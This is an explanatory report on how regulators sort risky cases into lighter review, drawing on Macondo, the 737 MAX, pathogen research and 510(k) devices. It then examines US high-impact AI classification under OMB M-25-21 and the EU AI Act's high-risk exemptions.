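Outsiders, unlike Meta's own auditors, usually learn how a case was sorted only when investigators publish their findings after an accident or a scandal. Official reports on an oil well, an airliner and research on dangerous viruses describe how people sent, or may have sent, a risky case to a lighter review. Medical devices are a harder example because the best-known figure about them is easy to misread.

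### An oil well in a category for ordinary wells

US federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. For a project with serious potential effects, they write a full environmental impact statement. If they are unsure, they write a shorter environmental assessment first. They can skip both by applying a "categorical exclusion", which covers a type of action that normally has no significant effects. Officials are supposed to look for "extraordinary circumstances" before they use one.

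In March and April 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, applied an exclusion to BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) traces how this happened. The well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on April 20, 2010. Eleven people died, and oil poured into the Gulf from almost 5,000 feet down.

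MMS wrote the exclusion in the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. Companies had drilled at least 330 Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. The exclusion did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or new or unusual technology, so officials could have given Macondo a fuller review without changing the rule. But after thousands of deepwater wells, Macondo may have looked routine to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* says MMS appears to have followed its own procedure.

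The staff who reviewed BP's plan checked for things in fixed places, such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They didn't analyse a blowout because MMS had already considered oil spills in its broader reviews of leasing in the Gulf. Those reviews covered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Another MMS office compared that figure with BP's clean-up capacity, but the figure never appeared in the environmental documents.

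The broader reviews were also incomplete. MMS estimated the chance of a large spill from the record in US waters, which left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months after a blowout in 1979. In a 2000 assessment, MMS had warned that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days and recommended more research, but it decided that none of the missing research was important enough to delay drilling. So by 2009, the reviewers were relying on earlier work that had never examined a disaster of this size.

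They also had little time, because the law gave MMS 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. Drilling permits had a separate exclusion, which applied if an approved plan already described the well. MMS approved two of Macondo's four permits on the day BP applied for them, the second five days before the explosion. BP was lobbying to expand the exemptions 11 days before the blowout, according to SEJ's *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* (2010).

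It's unclear how much a fuller review would have helped. An environmental assessment describes the effects of a spill and doesn't normally include a check of the well's cement. Properly assessing the worst case might have led MMS to require a better way to cap a well a mile underwater, which would have shortened the spill but not prevented it.

After the disaster, the agency that replaced MMS told companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios. It also planned to write environmental assessments for deepwater exploration plans. The Department of the Interior restricted the use of exclusions while it reviewed them, and the administration asked Congress to lift the 30-day limit.

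An AI office could make the same mistake with an exemption for "drafting tools". If it wrote the exemption when such tools only suggested wording, the exemption might later cover software that writes and sends letters refusing benefits.

### A rating that outlived the design

Boeing added a function called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to adjust how the plane handled. In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane in 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

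Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how much protection and analysis the system needs. If a failure could be "catastrophic", the design must not allow any single fault to cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", according to a 2019 safety recommendation from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The final MCAS design relied on one sensor at a time.

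During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it needed to move the tail further. The maximum movement in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but nobody properly revisited the rating.

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction far more important, as a rough calculation shows. The FAA's guidance allowed pilots one second to recognise an emergency and three more to react. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit and stopped in just over two seconds. Under the new limit, the tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, and would have kept moving for another five if the pilots did nothing.

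Boeing and the FAA had also considered how pilots would react to a slower movement, of 0.20 degrees a second, according to the newspaper The Peninsula. The real system moved 35% faster. The safety board found that Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor failure that might set off MCAS, so test pilots never faced the confusing alarms that would come with it.

Boeing employees did much of the sorting, using authority the FAA had delegated to them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is involved enough, but the panel thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.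 A 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general says that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers said they did not.

The outdated rating was only part of the problem. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel found too few FAA specialists on the project, and signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees authorized to approve design changes for the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* says Boeing was in effect auditing its own design. An independent engineer would also have needed to know about the new limit to question the old rating, but would have had less reason to keep quiet.

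Regulators grounded the plane, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA (2022) lists problems with the original version, including the single sensor, the repeated activations and the amount of tail movement. The new version compares two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how an advisory board re-examined Boeing's hazard assessments. The board had Boeing explain in writing how its assessments of the whole plane fitted with those of individual systems, and then accepted the analysis. In 2020 Congress also tightened the FAA's control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

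Australia's rules for government AI are meant to prevent this kind of error by requiring a new assessment after a "material" change, but they work only if someone recognises the change as material. Suppose a benefits department lets its software refuse 2% of claims without a caseworker, and later raises the limit to 8%. The engineers might see this as changing one number in a settings file, but the original rating was for a system that could refuse only a quarter as many claims.

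### Funders who decided what to refer

Some scientists make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a review for proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use pathogens enhanced in this way. The reviewers could examine only proposals that a funding agency referred to them, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), and their recommendations weren't binding. The agency therefore decided both whether a proposal needed the review and what to do about the result.

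By September 2022 the reviewers had received three proposals, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two were bird-flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and the government had since paused, so only one was new. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) puts the total at four by July 2025. Three of the four went ahead in modified form, and NIH didn't fund the other.

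It is unclear whether four referrals in more than seven years was too few. NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year that involved certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but most of them may not have enhanced a pathogen. The policy also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine development.

GAO said HHS could not know whether it was seeing every relevant proposal because it had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. A project with a 60% chance of creating an enhanced pathogen would go to special review only under the first reading. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion".

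The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH and EcoHealth Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, also from 2023, covers three awards to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to other laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH considered whether each award needed special review and referred none of them for it.

One project combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In May 2016 NIAID staff suspected it fell under the pause on funding for such work and asked EcoHealth for details. EcoHealth replied that the experiments were highly unlikely to produce anything that could cause disease. NIAID accepted this in July, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and report immediately if a virus grew much better than expected. NIAID reviewed the project again in 2018 under the new policy and reached the same conclusion. It set the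 growth limit for that year's work at ten times the growth of the natural strain.

The condition was a good idea because it tested NIAID's prediction against laboratory results. But EcoHealth's progress report, due in September 2019, arrived in August 2021. NIH was supposed to follow up within 30 days and took almost two years. When its staff read the report, they concluded that a virus had exceeded the limit and that the work might have needed special review after all. EcoHealth said it had reported the same experiment a year earlier, but NIH couldn't confirm this. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a progress report isn't immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly explained how or when EcoHealth should notify it.

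The inspector general didn't judge the science, so the audit can't show that NIH should have referred the project. It's also unclear whether research of this kind has ever caused an outbreak. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report could not name an incident that had definitely resulted from it. The eighth thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

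NIAID had an interest in whether a project went to special review, because it wanted to fund good research and the review could delay or block it. It also relied on information from EcoHealth, which stood to lose a grant. These interests don't prove bias. GAO described internal committees that were meant to keep referral decisions independent, and it mainly criticized the vague standard and HHS's secrecy. But the committees could help only when staff sent them cases. In 2020, NIAID staff noticed a possible problem with another EcoHealth award, asked about it and decided within a week that no further action was needed, without sending it to the committee.

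HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations by December 2025. By then a presidential order had directed the White House science office to write a new policy, and NIH had suspended funding for work the order classed as dangerous. The new policy came out in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an independent committee now reviews research instead of the funders doing so. The policy covers all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Violators can be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

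This removes the funder's conflict of interest but creates another, because researchers and universities must identify risky projects themselves before they apply, and they have even more to lose from a delay than the funder did. The penalties may make them report honestly, or may lead them to flag everything, as the banks did in Takáts's model. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. There are already signs of too much scrutiny. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

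### Devices cleared because they resemble older ones

Most new medical devices that need the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) permission go through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer compares its device with one already on the market, and the FDA clears the new device if it has the same purpose and any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective. The most demanding route, premarket approval, requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

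The weakness of 510(k) is that each device may closely resemble the one before it, while the last in a long chain has little in common with the first. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the history of a hip implant that its maker had recalled because too many patients needed a second operation. The chain of comparisons ran through 95 earlier devices, and nobody had to run a clinical trial of the implant before it went on sale.

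*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) is the source of the best-known figure on this route. It covers 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious injury or death. Of those devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the rest were exempt from either review.

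The 71% means little without the share of all devices that used the route. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) reports that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared about 12,160 devices through 510(k) and gave about 170 original premarket approvals, so 510(k) accounted for almost 99% of the total. The route therefore accounted for a smaller share of dangerous recalls than of devices.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
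|---|---|---|
| Clearances or approvals, 2003–2007 | about 12,160 | about 170 |
| High-risk recalls, 2005–2009 | 80 | 21 |
| Recalls per 100 clearances or approvals | 0.7 | 12 |

The rates are crude because the years don't match and many recalled devices had been on sale for longer. Counting the FDA's approvals of changes to existing devices would cut the second rate to about 2.5, which is still almost four times the first.

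That comparison doesn't show that 510(k) is adequate either. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, so we should expect a higher recall rate even if the review is excellent. To judge whether devices were sorted correctly, researchers would need to know how many of the 80 recalled devices would have failed a fuller review. A clinical trial might expose a bad design, but it can't detect contaminated parts that a factory starts using two years later.

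The FDA has cleared almost all AI-enabled devices through 510(k), so nearly every recall will come from that route, whether it is good or bad. It is more useful to compare recalls by cause, timing and clinical validation, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) does. Of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

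This fits the worry that similarity to an older device is a poor substitute for testing. An algorithm that reads scans can have the same purpose as an older one and still fail on images from a different hospital's scanner. However, companies choose whether to run clinical studies, and those that do may be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products have more users to notice faults. A software recall can involve only an update, so an early recall may mean that someone was checking for faults.

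The FDA has since tried to deal with devices that change after clearance. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. That could prevent the kind of drift that occurred with Boeing's MCAS, provided the plan rules out changes that large.

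### Why one remedy won't fix all four

The four cases went wrong for different reasons, so a check that would have caught one could easily have missed another.

| Case | Who sorted it | Weak point | Check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | MMS staff | The category described ordinary wells | Rewriting the category as drilling moved deeper |
| 737 MAX | Boeing staff with FAA authority | The rating described a weaker system | Comparing the final design with the one Boeing had rated |
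| Pathogen research | NIH's funding staff | The sorter had a stake in the answer | Asking outsiders to recheck proposals that NIH didn't refer |
| 510(k) devices | FDA staff, using the maker's comparison | Likeness to an old product stood in for safety | Testing the new device on patients |

An independent sorter who applied MMS's exclusion as the agency understood it might have exempted Macondo too. Rewriting the rating scale wouldn't have helped with MCAS, because the scale already had a "catastrophic" level that Boeing didn't use.

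Australia tells sorters to choose the higher rating when in doubt, but this has no effect when the sorter has no doubts, as seems to have happened with Macondo. NIAID had almost the same instruction and still referred very few projects. If those were the only risky projects, the instruction may have been enough. But a sorter who wants a project to go ahead can also settle a doubt by asking the applicant for reassurance.

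The causes also overlap, so an office that finds one explanation for a bad decision should keep looking for others. The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner from the 1960s, and its certification concentrated on what was new, so its similarity to an earlier product also played a part. MMS wasn't neutral in sorting cases either, because the law it worked under listed "expedited exploration and development" of offshore oil among its goals.

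### The exemptions nobody investigates

These cases can show how sorting goes wrong but not how often, because investigators study disasters and suspicious cases. Wells that MMS exempted and that then produced oil without trouble don't get official reports. The HHS inspector general chose EcoHealth's three awards because of existing concerns about them, and the agency that made the awards gives out more than $30 billion in research grants a year.

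Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The blowout warning in MMS's 2000 assessment applied to every deepwater well in the Gulf. If MMS had sent all 3,754 wells to fuller review, it would have reviewed more than 3,700 that never caused a disaster on the scale of Macondo.

That might still have been worthwhile. BP says the spill cost it about $65 billion, or roughly $17 million for each of those wells. If a fuller review had a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, it would have been worth up to about $170,000 per well, before counting the deaths or anyone else's losses. If it had no chance, because the reviewers would not have looked at the well's cement, it would have been worth nothing. The reports on Macondo don't estimate that chance. An AI office could start to estimate it for its own process by fully reviewing a random sample of the uses it has put on the light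 track, including those that have never caused trouble.

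## How do governments decide which AI uses get the heavy review?

Each year most US federal agencies report their AI uses and mark the ones they consider "high-impact", which must meet extra requirements. The government publishes the list, so somebody could draw a sample from it. The European Union has a list of sensitive uses with several exemptions, and the maker of a system makes the first decision about whether it is covered. In both places, whoever classifies a use often has a reason to prefer one answer.

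### The "principal basis" test

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run themselves. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, defines high-impact AI by what people do with its output. The output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect can be on:

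- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes
- access to critical government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memo adds 15 kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, police risk assessments of individuals and screening of applicants for federal jobs. The entry on benefits covers decisions on applications, checks on whether people still qualify, fraud detection and penalties.

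The presumption that an AI use is high-impact is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official who thinks a fraud detector merely helps investigators could conclude that the presumption never applied and document nothing. A more careful official at another agency would presume that an identical detector is high-impact and document why it does not qualify, so the two agencies would report the same kind of system differently.

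OMB tells agencies that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a use may still get the heavy review when a person makes the final decision. But OMB doesn't specify how much that person must rely on the AI's output for the use to count as high-impact. New York City's hiring law at least compares the weight given to a score with the weight given to other criteria.

The wording also allows for more than one principal basis. If a caseworker relied mainly on both a score and an interview, the score would still count. People tend to lose this when they paraphrase. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report by Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, describes the test as whether AI is "the principal basis". If agencies read it that way, they are applying a stricter test than OMB wrote,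 and fewer systems will meet it.

The Biden administration's 2024 memo had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that the definition of a rights-impacting system also included a principal basis. The old policy differed more from the new one in its list of presumed uses. *The impact of new requirements and guidance for AI governance* (Mondaq) reports that the old presumption covered AI that agencies used "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of listed decisions. A score that influenced a caseworker without being a main reason for the decision would have fallen under the old presumption, but it can fall outside the new one.

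### What the label requires

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use. It must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system for harm, train its operators, and keep suitable human oversight. It must also give people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and offer users and the public a way to comment. An agency that can't comply must stop using the AI. The deadline for existing uses was 3 April 2026.

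The closest thing to an examination is a step in the impact assessment, where someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the comments before signing, but can sign anyway. OMB wants agencies to place the authority to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", so the signature may come from someone fairly close to the programme staff who want the system.

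According to Langevin, the new memo weakens or drops several protections in the 2024 memo. Agencies no longer have to give the public notice in plain language or let people opt out of AI decisions. They also choose how often to reassess a system, whereas under the 2024 memo they were expected to monitor it continuously.

The newsletter tool from earlier examples would face almost none of this. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents, improving prose and summarising meetings, that an agency can report together on a form. So there are three tracks: everyday uses can share a form, other uses need their own entries in the inventory, and high-impact uses always need their own entries and must also follow the seven practices.

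### Leaving the heavy track

An agency has three ways to avoid some or all of the practices without giving up the AI.

An agency can decide that an AI use isn't high-impact even if it falls in a category presumed to be. An official must document the decision and notify the agency's chief AI officer, but the memo doesn't require the chief AI officer to agree first. The chief AI officer can overturn the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

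The agency can call the use a pilot. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't define "small" or "short".

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make that decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year.

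Of these, the waiver takes the most paperwork and may remove only one of the seven practices, while deciding that a use was never high-impact removes all seven. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* looked at about 20 agencies' plans from autumn 2025 and found none that disclosed an approved waiver. That was six months before the deadline, so agencies had little need for waivers yet. But if waivers stay rare while decisions to drop the label accumulate, an obvious explanation would be that dropping the label takes less paperwork.

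Chief AI officers also have two jobs that can conflict. They must promote AI in their agencies, and they must make sure somebody identifies the risky uses. The infectious disease institute that decided which virus research to refer for special review was in a similar position.

Agencies sort their AI uses differently. FedScoop describes a committee at the Department of Transportation that advises on rights and safety, and a checklist at the Department of Energy. According to Langevin, a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still working out its procedure. The same fraud detector might go to a panel of experts in one agency and a single official in another.

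### What agencies reported for 2025

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 3,611 AI uses across 41 agencies. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence services. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact. They gave another 110 a new label for uses they had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
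|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

In 2024 the equivalent share was about 16%, or 351 of the 2,133 uses that FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives as that year's total. The number of labelled uses has since risen by 94 and the categories have changed, so the lower share doesn't show that the Trump administration's narrower test exempted a quarter of the risky systems. FedScoop notes, for example, that the new examples don't mention election integrity or copying a person's voice without consent.

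NASA's reporting explains more than a third of the drop. The agency reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development, and that its actual use of AI had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

Systems that appear in both years give a cleaner comparison. Brookings matched more than 1,000 of them by agency and name. Of the matched systems with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, and eight others gained one. The number of labelled systems in this group therefore fell from 207 to 183, or about 12%, while the labelled share of all systems fell by about 25%. Much of the difference must come from the entries that Brookings couldn't match, most of them presumably new, which agencies labelled less often. The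 counts are consistent with the new systems being less risky, but also with agencies sorting them more leniently than old ones.

Nine of the 32 uses that lost their labels were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One use that lost its label is machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But if software ranks a real threat last, an agent may read it too late, even though the software didn't decide what to do about it.

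### Two agencies that work on health

Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, has almost half of all the high-impact labels. Across the rest of the government, 7% of AI uses are labelled high-impact. Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more uses than any other agency and labelled two of them high-impact.

VA treats patients, while much of HHS funds research, regulates products and pays for care that others provide. HHS may also have more tools that only summarise documents. But Brookings counts 89 HHS uses in health and medical services, and HHS itself considered at most two of them high-impact. VA reported 166 health uses and 215 high-impact uses in total, so at least 49 of its high-impact uses were outside health.

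VA's standard could be the unusual one. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives examples of VA's high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. A bad summary could mislead a doctor, but the voice bot seems suited to lighter review unless it tells callers whether they qualify for something. An agency that applies the high-impact label broadly will review some uses more heavily than necessary, but the comparison with HHS can't show how much of the gap comes from VA's caution and how much from HHS's leniency.

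Still, different missions alone probably don't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between two departments that do so much medical work. Officials are most likely reading the same sentence differently. A simple test would be to give both departments the same 20 system descriptions and compare the labels.

NASA's explanation is more convincing. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that strict standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research, and that the agency had completed an impact assessment for every use. NASA identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that they did not meet the criteria. A system that nobody relies on yet can't be a main reason for a decision. The difficulty will come later, if engineers gradually come to depend on a research tool and nobody repeats the assessment.

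Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's policies, objected that AI usually informs a person who then decides, and that it is hard to tell afterwards whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision. Friedler thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, and would ask only whether the AI is part of making the decision.

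Friedler's question is easier to answer, but it would put many more systems under heavy review. For example, a search tool that finds the relevant regulation for a caseworker is also part of the process. Unless agencies hired more reviewers, each system would get less attention. Friedler also helped write the policy that OMB replaced, so a preference for broader review is unsurprising.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM, the federal personnel office, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category that needs more risk management. However, pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to belong in that category. The two positions are compatible if a human recruiter really does the evaluating, but OPM's reading makes it easy for agencies to assume this.

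### Labels that disappeared, and safeguards nobody described

Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop reports that some added detail and some removed the high-impact label from particular uses, but it gives no count of the removals.

The timing of the dropped labels is suspicious. The high-impact label was mostly a description until the deadline, after which an agency had to switch off any labelled AI system that did not comply. This suddenly increased the incentive to find that a system had never been high-impact. But the deadline also forced agencies to finish assessments they had put off, and some of those would honestly have ended in a lower rating, as NASA's did. An investigator could distinguish evasion from honest reassessment by checking whether the dropped labels were concentrated among systems that had not met the requirements. If an agency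 removed labels just as often from systems that already complied, evasion would be a poor explanation.

Many of the uses that kept the label lack information about safeguards. In AI Analytics' count, information on each of eight safeguards is missing from 317 or 318 of the 445 high-impact entries, or about 71%. Only 16 entries list an established way to appeal, while 78 list one in progress and 34 list appeals as not applicable.

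Those numbers overstate the problem, because OMB requires the safeguard answers only for fully deployed uses. An agency that is still building a system may leave them blank. Brookings provides a better figure. It looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. A use counts toward that figure if even one answer is missing, so it doesn't mean that 85% have no protections.

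A blank answer doesn't necessarily mean "no". Friedler told FedScoop that VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024, and that it might still be applying the same care without publishing it. If it isn't, veterans get little benefit from its 215 labels, the most of any agency.

### The European list and its exemptions

The EU AI Act has two routes into its high-risk category. The first is for AI that is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside check before sale. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a code of practice.

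A listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by materially influencing a decision, and it must meet at least one of four conditions. In a benefits office they might look like this:

- **A narrow procedural task:** software turns scanned claim forms into tidy database entries.
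- **Improving finished human work:** software polishes the wording of a decision letter that an officer has already written.
- **Spotting patterns in past decisions:** software flags that one office refuses far more claims than the others, and a person reviews the finding before anyone changes a decision.
- **Preparing for an assessment:** software translates or indexes the documents before an officer reads them.

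The one exception to the exemptions is that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or behaviour. A tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance profiles them, so its vendor couldn't avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. Under OPM's reading, an American agency using the same tool could probably avoid heavy review for that reason.

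The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning beforehand, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority that asks for it. The authority can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the obligations. Under the Act, authorities may use the database when they choose what to check.

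Under this arrangement, the person answering the question knows the software but may not know the office. A vendor might intend its score as background information for officers who have 20 minutes per claim, but if the office gives them three minutes, the score may decide most cases.

Whether a system gets the heavy review can depend more on whether it is on the high-risk list than on how much harm it could do. The list includes scores that decide who gets housing support. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of bias outside the high-risk category, and says such bias can restrict people's rights. A street trader who loses a licence because of a faulty score might lose as much income as someone wrongly refused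 benefits.

It can be hard to tell which category a system belongs in. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Lawmakers later changed the text, partly by adding the exemptions, so these figures don't estimate how many systems are high-risk under the final Act.

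### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The main obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems put on the market before the new date must meet the obligations only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule goes by when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A benefits office could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that somebody else first installed in 2027, and run it for months without the new obligations. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Even without such an incentive, a company can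 fail to update a system's rating, as Boeing did with MCAS.

The sharpest disagreement was over exempted systems. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems they had declared exempt. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, arguing that the change would undermine accountability and tempt providers to claim exemptions they didn't deserve.

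The adopted law keeps registration and simplifies it. The European Parliament and Council call the database entry "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they deleted from the form the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk.

A provider must still name the condition it relies on, so the public can see that it claims its system does, for example, a preparatory task. They won't see the argument for that claim unless the provider chooses to publish it. A national authority can still demand the full assessment, but the summaries would have helped it decide which providers to demand one from. Leaving them out seems to save little work, since providers must write down their reasoning anyway and would only have had to copy a few sentences of it.

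For AI in products, the Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Systems used only for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This exception applies whatever the maker intended the system for.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's draft is dated 19 May 2026. Examples should help most with uses near a boundary, such as software that only sends claims to the right caseworker. However, guidelines can't change the Act, and a court could interpret it differently from the Commission.

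### One benefits system under both tests

Suppose a welfare department receives 10,000 claims a month. Software ranks them by the predicted chance that the claimant doesn't qualify, using income history, address changes and past claims. A human officer decides every claim.

In one version of the system, officers read all 10,000 claims and see each claim's rank at the top of its file. In another, they have time to investigate only the 500 highest-ranked claims and pay the rest after a routine check. A much simpler tool uses only the type of benefit to send each claim to the right team.

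| Version | US test | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Officers read every claim and see its rank | Depends on how far officers rely on the rank | High-risk, because it helps to evaluate eligibility and profiles claimants |
| Officers investigate only the top 500 | High-impact on the better reading | High-risk for the same reasons |
| Software sends each claim to a team | Not high-impact | Outside the benefits entry, on the Commission's reading |

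Under the American rules, whether the second version gets heavy review depends on which decision the agency considers. A refusal is based on the officer's investigation, but the choice of which claimants to investigate is based on the ranking. OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and its list includes fraud detection, so choosing whom to investigate ought to qualify for heavy review, at least where an investigation delays someone's money. An official who wanted to avoid that review could consider only refusals.

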